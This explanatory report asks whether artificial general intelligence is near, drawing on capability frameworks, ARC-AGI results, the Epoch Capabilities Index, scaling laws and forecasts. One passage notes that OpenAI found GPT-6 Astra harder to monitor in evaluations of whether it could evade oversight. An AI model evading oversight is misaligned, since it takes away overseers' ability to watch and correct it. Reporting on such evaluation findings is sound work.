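# Is artificial general intelligence near? Evidence from capability tests, reliability, forecasts and public trust

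## What is artificial general intelligence, and what would it mean for it to be near?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* contrasts it with narrow AI, which is capable only in specialized domains, such as chess. Researchers have no agreed test for AGI, and they disagree about how far off it is.

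On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Days later, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Without those, nobody can check a claim that AGI has arrived or a prediction that it is two or forty years away.

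### The term and its drift

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and do any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine or factory, piloting an airplane or planning a battle. He added that such systems did not have to be conscious or work the way a brain does.

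In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes how the term spread by another route. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". "Strong AI" was already in use, but it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers used it for a separate claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He also had doubts about "general", because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, so generality comes in degrees.

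Since then people have stretched the term in two directions. Many now use it for superhuman intelligence, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complained to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. But generality is separate from ability, since a system can be superhuman but narrow, like a pocket calculator, or general but barely articulate, like the first large language models. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig therefore argued in 2023 that AGI already existed, because language models at the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

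Critics think the term's vagueness is convenient. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of those trying to build it. The term has certainly had financial stakes, since an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft made AGI a contractual trigger. Brockman said at the Astra briefing that this link was gone, and he now described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had come close to dismissing the term as irrelevant marketing, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese commentary on what it would take for AGI to have really arrived. The criticism applies more to AGI as a slogan than to particular definitions, some of which are precise enough to score systems against.

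### How developers make current systems

Today's leading systems start as large neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a huge number of adjustable values. In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the network an enormous body of text and adjust those values so that it gets better at predicting the next word. Predicting well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Agüera y Arcas suggests that mastering language can lead to every other kind of ability. He told Musser that linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separated in language models. They are more separate in people, since brain damage can take away a person's speech and leave mathematics, chess and musical composition intact.

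The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure grades the results, and training reinforces whatever led to high grades. This works best when a computer can grade the results quickly and cheaply, as it can by running tests on code or checking many mathematical answers. Developers also use ratings from people and other models, which are less exact. Much ordinary work is harder to grade because the results take time to appear. A shopkeeper's bad decision in March, for example, may not show up in the accounts until June. Such training therefore probably makes models better at tasks that are easy to check than at other tasks.

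Finally, developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a browser or a code editor. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the job is done or abandoned. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) describes Astra working this way across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications. Claims about what a model can do usually describe the model together with its setup, which can greatly affect the results. The AGI Society notes that on one test of exploring unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

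### Four families of definition and one imagined system

Would an AI system count as AGI if it wrote software better than almost any engineer but ran a small shop badly? In the shop, it would have to order stock, set prices, deal with a supplier who delivers late and decide whom to believe about a missing crate. Suppose that it forgot what it had agreed with people, repeated its mistakes and was losing money within a few months.

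It is not by Gubrud's definition, because running a factory was one of his examples. Later definitions give more varied answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, lists eight definitions. Those most relevant to timing fall into three families, and a fourth family concerns learning.

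**Matching human cognitive abilities.** One version, from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes a well-educated adult as the standard and uses psychologists' models of human cognition to divide intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. The imagined system would do well on reasoning but badly on long-term memory, so it would fall short of AGI, though its overall score might look respectable. A much stricter standard is to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The imagined system would fail that standard on its handling of the shop alone.

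**Doing economically valuable work.** OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A related definition, common in expert surveys, covers systems that equal or beat a typical person in most professions. Whether the system meets these definitions depends on why its shop failed. If retail is an odd gap in otherwise broad abilities, the system could still qualify, because "most" allows exceptions. If the shop failed because the system cannot manage months of loosely specified work with other people, it does not qualify, because the same weakness will affect its work in management, teaching and much of the rest of the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that the charter doesn't specify which tasks count or what "most" means.

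**Learning new skills efficiently.** On this view, the evidence that counts is how quickly a system learns something new. The list of things it can already do is weak evidence, because enough training can produce almost any particular skill. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet; it would have read far less than people have and would learn better than they do. The imagined system's record therefore settles little. One would have to see whether a few weeks of experience in its first shop helped it run the second.

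**Automating AI research.** Under this definition, AGI is a system that can do all or nearly all of the work of developing better AI. Much of that work is programming, so the imagined system has a real chance of meeting the definition. It would also need to choose worthwhile experiments and interpret the results, and skill at programming does not guarantee that it could. If it could, it would count as AGI even though it could not keep a small shop solvent.

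So two people could agree on every fact about this system and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. But the choice of definition has practical consequences, because a system that automates AI research, the threshold in the last family, could speed up the development of one that can run the shop, which would bring the other thresholds closer too. Agreeing on a definition would not end the dispute either. Sarma and colleagues find that people with the same background, employer and evidence still often disagree widely about timing.

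### Capability, reliability and trust

Suppose a later version of the system runs the shop at a profit for a month. It has then shown a capability, which is something a system can do on at least some attempts. Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, measure capability in roughly this sense.

Reliability is how consistently the system does what it can do, across repeated attempts and changed conditions. A system can be much more capable than it is reliable. If it gets a day's ordering right nine times out of ten and its errors are independent, it has about a 4% chance of getting thirty days in a row right. How much that matters depends on how serious the errors are. Ordering too many crates of lemonade is a nuisance, but filing a false tax return is much worse. Some definitions of AGI include reliability without naming it. The phrase "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's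 charter is an example, since a system that needs a human to check every step is hardly autonomous. At Astra's launch, Fried cautioned that it remained to be seen how well the model could handle advanced tasks in real use without critical errors.

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, or on the institution behind it, when its failure could harm them. People can trust a system more or less than its reliability warrants. A shop owner may let an unreliable system run the shop because it talks well, or refuse a reliable one after reading about somebody else's disaster. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability.

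Trust matters more as models become more capable, but greater capability is not itself a reason to trust them. Amelia Glaese, a research vice president at OpenAI, told reporters at the launch that people have to be able to trust models more as the models do more on their own. Astra was more capable, but OpenAI acknowledged that it was also harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight, and called this decline in monitoring serious.

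### What a claim that AGI is near has to contain

Evidence can count for or against the claim that AGI is near once the claim specifies a definition of AGI, a probability and a date. For example, the claim could be that there is a 50% chance that by the end of 2030 some AI system will be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

The definition has to specify which event counts as AGI's arrival, as well as which abilities it requires. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when widespread products use it, and when it measurably affects society. These stages can be decades apart. American manufacturing took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show sector-wide productivity gains. Use can also spread quickly after release, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users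 within two months. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

Changing only the wording of the question can move forecasts of artificial general intelligence by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Since jobs consist largely of tasks, this 69-year gap is surprisingly large and is a reason to distrust the precision of both dates.

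Forecasts usually come as medians, which are easy to misread. A forecaster's median is the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It may not be the year she thinks most likely, and it is little guide to how soon the event might come. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 2035 for AGI. The first gives it a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, but thinks it may take another century if it hasn't arrived by 2035. The second gives it a 2% chance by the end of 2028 and is almost certain it will arrive by 2045. Anyone deciding what to do next year would want to know which forecaster to believe, and can't learn that from the median.

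A group's median is its middle answer, and it hides disagreement. If five people answer 2028, 2029, 2040, 2080 and 2100, the median is 2040, even though two of them expect AGI very soon and two think it is more than half a century away.

A single outcome rarely proves a probabilistic forecast wrong. Someone who gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 would not be proved wrong if it arrived in 2029. The usual check is to collect many forecasts and see whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Sarma and colleagues report that the field lacks enough resolved forecasts to do this, so forecasters have to be judged on their record on other questions instead.

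How soon counts as near also depends on the decision being made. Fifteen years is a long time for an investor but a short time for a student choosing a profession, and a government may be justified in preparing for even a modest chance of AGI within three years. Sarma and colleagues compare the problem to military planning, where officials prepare for an attack they consider unlikely because the consequences would be serious. In wargames held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

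## How close do current systems come to published definitions of general intelligence?

Most definitions of AGI don't include a way to score a system against them. The most detailed attempt to provide one is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which uses a well-educated adult as the standard. On its scale, where 100% would be AGI, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

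### A score built from tests of human ability

The scale is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that draws on more than a century of test results. Psychologists looked for groups of mental tests on which the same people tended to do well, and took each group as evidence of an underlying ability. Almost all the major clinical intelligence tests now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

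Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten domains worth ten points each, with each domain's points divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people know, and one each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules. One sample question describes a can of Pringles with moldy chips inside and asks whether a shopper carrying it to the cashier is likely to know about the mold. To test memory storage, a grader might ask the system to summarize the ending of a novel draft it saw the day before.

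The framework describes tasks rather than fixing a set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers, but also lets two graders give the same model different scores.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
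| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing improved most between the two models, while three domains did not improve. In retrieval, both models earned four of the six points for producing ideas fluently and none of the four points for avoiding invented facts. Neither model earned any points for memory storage, because neither could keep what it learned in one conversation for use in a later one.

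Developers partly make up for this weakness with search tools and long context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the weakness without removing it. Rereading everything takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

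These scores are more than a year old, and Hendrycks and colleagues give figures for only these two models on their project website. A 2026 model would probably score higher. For example, GPT-5 got zero for adapting to unstated rules, and the best models are now very good at games that require this skill. No total for a 2026 model seems to have been published, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The 100% mark describes someone who has mastered every domain on the list, which many people with university degrees have not.

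### What an average hides

A system could score 90% on this scale with no long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues point this out and recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total. Any single figure has the same drawback, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different kind of average. An ordinary average lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. Fourati argues that abilities depend on each other (reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs long-term memory), so a severe weakness should pull the whole score down. The proposal uses generalized means, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p. For n domain scores, s₁ to sₙ, the formula is:

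Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/s for all the scores. The formula is undefined at p = 0 because it uses 1/p, so the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores, replaces it there. Fourati's final measure is the average value of Mₚ as p runs from −1 to 1.

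Suppose system A scores 60% in all ten domains, while system B scores 100% in five of them and 20% in the other five. Both have an ordinary average of 60%. Since A's scores are all equal, every generalized mean is 60%, and so is its final score. B's geometric mean is the square root of 100 × 20, or about 45%. Its harmonic mean is 10 / (5/100 + 5/20), or about 33%. Averaged over the whole range of p, B's generalized mean is about 45%, so its final score is about 15 points below A's.

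By this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. A single zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5's score depends heavily on how tiny that number is. With Fourati's choice, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%. If its memory storage counted as 1% instead of practically nothing, the geometric mean would be about 39%, although someone using the model would hardly notice the difference.

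The objection to the ordinary average still holds despite this problem, but how severely to penalize a gap in ability depends on what the system is for. An office manager who forgets every conversation overnight cannot do the job, whereas a translator hardly needs a sense of rhythm.

### Comparing systems with a sample of people

Google DeepMind's 2023 *Levels of AGI* framework treated general intelligence as a matter of degree. It rated systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover, and defined its levels by percentiles of human performance. It left open how to measure a system's distance from human abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposed a way to measure this.

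They list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic faculties at once. They treat speed as a separate measurement because it depends partly on hardware, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues include it among their ten domains.

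A system would take a broad set of tests, kept private so that it could not have seen the answers in training, and an independent party would audit the results. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions, with the same access to tools. The system's result for each faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperforms. Because these results are not combined, a high result for one faculty would not hide a low result for another.

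Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the human median on any of the ten faculties to struggle with at least some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many settings. Relatively few people in the human sample would meet that standard, since most people are below average at something. A system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

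Nobody has yet placed a real system on this scale. Burnell and colleagues show only hypothetical profiles, and they say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The shortage matters most for learning, because the 2025 scores suggest that models were weakest there.

Researchers also disagree about what to test. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate a whole system, including its built-in tools, because users get the whole system and its parts may be impossible to separate. They admit this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Under their method, a model that keeps careful notes in a file might therefore do well on memory, but Hendrycks and colleagues would probably regard the file as another contortion.

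### Learning unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test how efficiently a system learns new skills. François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised them, proposes adjusting for what the system already knows and how much experience it gets. ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, would consider a system AGI if it learned as efficiently as humans do. Its tests require little prior knowledge, and people without special training can solve them.

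The original version of ARC-AGI consisted of visual puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% on it in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, but OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% at the end of that year, according to a note by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. ARC Prize released a harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. ARC Prize (2025) reported that language models without additional reasoning methods scored 0%, although at least two people had solved each task. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by December 2025 scored 37.6%. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

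The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games with no instructions, rules or stated goals (ARC Prize, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player has to explore, work out how the game responds, discover what counts as winning and plan a way to win. The test also measures how many actions this takes, because a system that wins only after trying everything has not learned efficiently.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. About 500 members of the public provided the baseline, which is the median number of actions among the players who completed each level. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI. However, the run cost about $17,000, which would have paid people for more than 1,300 attempts at a game.

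Astra achieved this with the setup that preserves its reasoning. In the foundation's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% in the standard setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard setup, 81.2%.

It is unclear which score to use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the official setup. That setup makes a model lose its train of thought between moves, which seems odd because a person playing these games would not. But a common setup lets researchers compare models from different companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. No current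 model has fully met that requirement.

Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired to work on ARC-AGI-3, explained in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that an unsolved benchmark is strong evidence that AGI has not arrived, but a solved one does not show that it has. The foundation likewise declines to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals and much of the real world does not. It warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which counts against the suspicion that it is moving the goalposts by planning to release ARC-AGI-4, a test of inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

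Results from smaller systems support that caution. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters (adjustable values), tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 in this year's contest. That is close to the best commercial model's score a year earlier, though the two scores may not be strictly comparable, and such a small model can presumably do little else. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, using an open-source model without internet access. Frieder attributes the results to many complementary choices. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, the agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The scores therefore reflect good engineering around the model as well as its own ability to learn.

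The ARC-AGI-2 scores of the leading models of late 2026 also weaken one of Fourati's arguments. Fourati supported the 24% figure by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored only about 10% and 18% on that test, much closer to 24% than to the average for ordinary people. By the same reasoning, the late-2026 models would be almost fully general, which the test's makers do not believe.

### Does AGI already exist?

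Some researchers think AI has already reached general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) cites as examples Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 argument and a 2026 comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks.

The case for counting current models as generally intelligent is stronger than it may sound, because it seems unfair to hold machines to a higher standard than people. A person who can't do calculus or carry a tune still has general intelligence. Today's best models can write, program, prove theorems and learn unfamiliar games, which is a wider range than almost any individual can manage. Someone with severe amnesia may be unable to form new memories but can still reason about an unfamiliar problem, so a score of zero for memory storage might not disqualify a model.

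Hendrycks and colleagues use the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. They say a system with a very high total score but no memory storage would be "functionally impaired" by a kind of amnesia. Both sides can be right, because a person with amnesia is generally intelligent but would not match a well-educated adult across the ten domains and would have great difficulty holding most jobs.

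Goldfeder and colleagues object on different grounds. They read Chen and his co-authors as claiming that language alone can be enough for intelligence, and respond with a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak: could a machine make a cup of coffee if sent to a random kitchen? This is a good test of adapting to new surroundings, but it also requires working hands, so a paralyzed person would fail it. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they want to measure the mind separately from the body. A fairer version of the coffee test would let the machine instruct someone else to do the physical work.

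The claim that AGI exists is therefore defensible if "general" means broad and often as good as people, but much harder to defend if it means having no serious gaps. The evidence on the stricter standard is old, but nobody has published newer scores showing that the gaps have closed.

### Is "general" the wrong target?

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, would rather drop the concept of general intelligence. They argue that human intelligence is not general. In their view, evolution made people good at what survival required, such as moving around and making plans, and people mistake this for generality because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but he is good only by comparison with other people, since computer programs that are not especially hard to write easily beat him.

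No system with finite resources can meet a definition of AGI that covers every task a computer could in principle perform. Goldfeder and colleagues say that a definition covering only what people can do should not use the word "general". They add that definitions based on performance are hard to test because the list of tasks keeps growing.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the claim that human intelligence is not general confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people never have enough of these, and in practice can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

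They are probably right, but this has little bearing on whether AGI is near. Common definitions compare AI with people, and a machine that could do nearly all human mental work would be just as important if people turned out to be specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that terminology matters when it sets the goal of a whole field. They argue, fairly, that imitating people is too narrow an aim for researchers when AI could also do useful things that people cannot.

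Their argument from mathematics is weaker. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single learning method is best for every problem. The theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, including vast numbers with no pattern to learn. The problems people care about have a lot in common, so a single system may be able to learn many of them well.

As a replacement, they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which could learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and could also do tasks that people cannot. They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This is better than a fixed list of accomplishments, but "important" is no easier to define than "economically valuable", and a full test would still need an ever-growing list of tasks. Changing the target also does not make the milestone look more distant. ARC-AGI-3 measures adaptation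 on a small scale, and ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026. Less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored about eight times as high, even with the standard setup.

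## How fast is general capability rising across many tests?

By September 2026 the best AI models scored 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, had expected faster progress than most forecasters and still predicted only 32% by the end of the year. Models clearly became much better at this kind of mathematics quickly. FrontierMath now has little further use, because the next model can gain at most six points, and some of those may depend on mistakes in the answer key.

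### Why single benchmarks wear out

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. A test on which every model scores zero is just as uninformative. Any one benchmark therefore measures progress well only while models score in the middle of its range.

Scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with ability. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include a benchmark's answers. This problem is called contamination. SWE-bench Verified, a popular test in which models fix bugs in real software, is particularly exposed to it. In a statement quoted by the software company Tessl, OpenAI said contamination is hard to avoid because both the test and the software are public and widely discussed.

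Training text can raise a model's benchmark score even if it contains none of the test questions. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) compares word frequencies in several bodies of training text with those in the benchmarks. Models scored higher on a benchmark when the word frequencies in their training text were closer to the benchmark's, and choosing training documents for this similarity raised the score.

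Developers also train towards the tests that customers watch, which need not involve cheating. If a company creates thousands of practice programming tasks because a programming benchmark is prominent, its model really will get better at programming. But anyone who treats the score as a measure of general ability will overestimate how much the model has improved overall.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

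The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces these problems by combining many benchmarks, even though few models have been tested on all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the original method, which resembles item response theory. Educational testers use that theory to compare students who sat different exams.

Every model has a capability, C, and every benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope, α, which describes how sharply scores rise as models become more capable. Epoch AI gives the expected score as:

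expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A more capable model should score higher, and a less capable one lower.

Capabilities and difficulties are not known in advance, so both have to be estimated from the scores. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one each have a slope of 0.1. An old model has taken only the easy one and scored 50%, and a new model has taken only the hard one and also scored 50%. Those two results are not enough to compare the models, but a third model has taken both benchmarks and scored 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. By the formula, its capability is about 20 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and about 10 points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore about 30 points harder, and the new model is about 30 points more capable than the old one.

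Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Real scores never fit the formula perfectly, so Epoch AI uses Bayesian statistics to find the range of values that could plausibly have produced them. Barry (2026) argues in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The calculation doesn't use its release date, its developer or the computing power behind it. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

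The slope helps explain why some benchmarks saturate quickly. ARC-AGI and the coding test WeirdML have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4. The table shows Epoch AI's expected scores for models at 140 and 150, and scores calculated with the formula for models at 160 and 170.

| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
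| 170 | 88% | 99% |

ARC-AGI distinguishes a model scoring 140 from one scoring 150 very well, but hardly distinguishes 160 from 170. WeirdML is less sensitive in the middle of the range but stays useful for longer.

The index assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so people and models do not belong on a single scale of difficulty. It estimates four separate abilities instead. This objection does little to weaken comparisons between models, which the index is mainly for, but it does mean that nobody can use the index to tell how many points remain before AGI.

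### The speed-up since late 2024

The best score on the index rose from about 126 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to about 162 in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. In that month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long stretches of working before they answer. Developers also began to rely more on reinforcement learning around then.

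A gain of 14 points a year is fast enough that a model can go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI in about a year. That improvement takes about 13 points on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML, or two and a half years at this pace.

The estimated size of the speed-up depends on the method. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put it at 90% and dated it to April 2024, some months before the first reasoning model came out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the ECI, the length of task that models can complete, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with the line for reasoning models two to three times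 as steep as the line for other models. Several steadily accelerating curves did almost as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain, as does whether the change was sudden.

Progress on WeirdML did not speed up. This may be because the test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training models for such conditions. But WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

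The industry-wide trend can also mislead, because different companies lead at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company may therefore have had a single boost from large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, Anthropic's recent acceleration repeats OpenAI's earlier one, and there is less reason to expect another doubling.

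Recent scores are high even for the faster trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted before GPT-6 Astra came out, reaches about 168 in that month, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. One model at the top of the range is weak evidence that the pace has changed again.

### Measuring prediction directly

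Benchmarks test finished models. Developers also track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. They normally measure it on text they kept out of training. Loss has no maximum score, so it stays informative long after a benchmark would have saturated.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how a model's loss is calculated, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, its loss on that word is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. If it gives 25%, the loss is about 1.39. The model's loss on a whole text, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all the text's tokens (words or pieces of words), and a lower loss means better predictions.

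Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as developers use larger models and more data. They call these regularities scaling laws. A common form is:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D here is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text. It is above zero because nobody can predict every word of a text they haven't read. Researchers estimate E and the other constants from experiments.

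The exponents are small, so improvement takes a lot of computing power. If the avoidable part of the loss, everything above E, is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, ten times as much computing power removes about 11% of it. Another tenfold increase removes about 11% of what is left, which is a smaller amount. Other things being equal, the loss should therefore fall more slowly as progress continues.

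But a scaling law describes one way of training, and developers keep finding better ones. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power would have, and better model designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The benefit of careful data selection may be smaller in large models, which have room to also learn from poorer text. Patel and Han also think that new designs mattered mostly because they made very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models would not show.

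### OpenAI's loss record

Companies rarely publish their loss figures, but OpenAI did in November 2026, when its chief scientist proposed loss as a common measure of progress (Pachocki, 2026). His paper, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that prediction is the main source of a model's intelligence, and that most other techniques only harness it. Prediction is mathematically equivalent to compression, because a text that is easy to predict can be stored in less space.

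The record of pretraining loss covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. METR, which evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% of its value each year, and now rises by about 17%.

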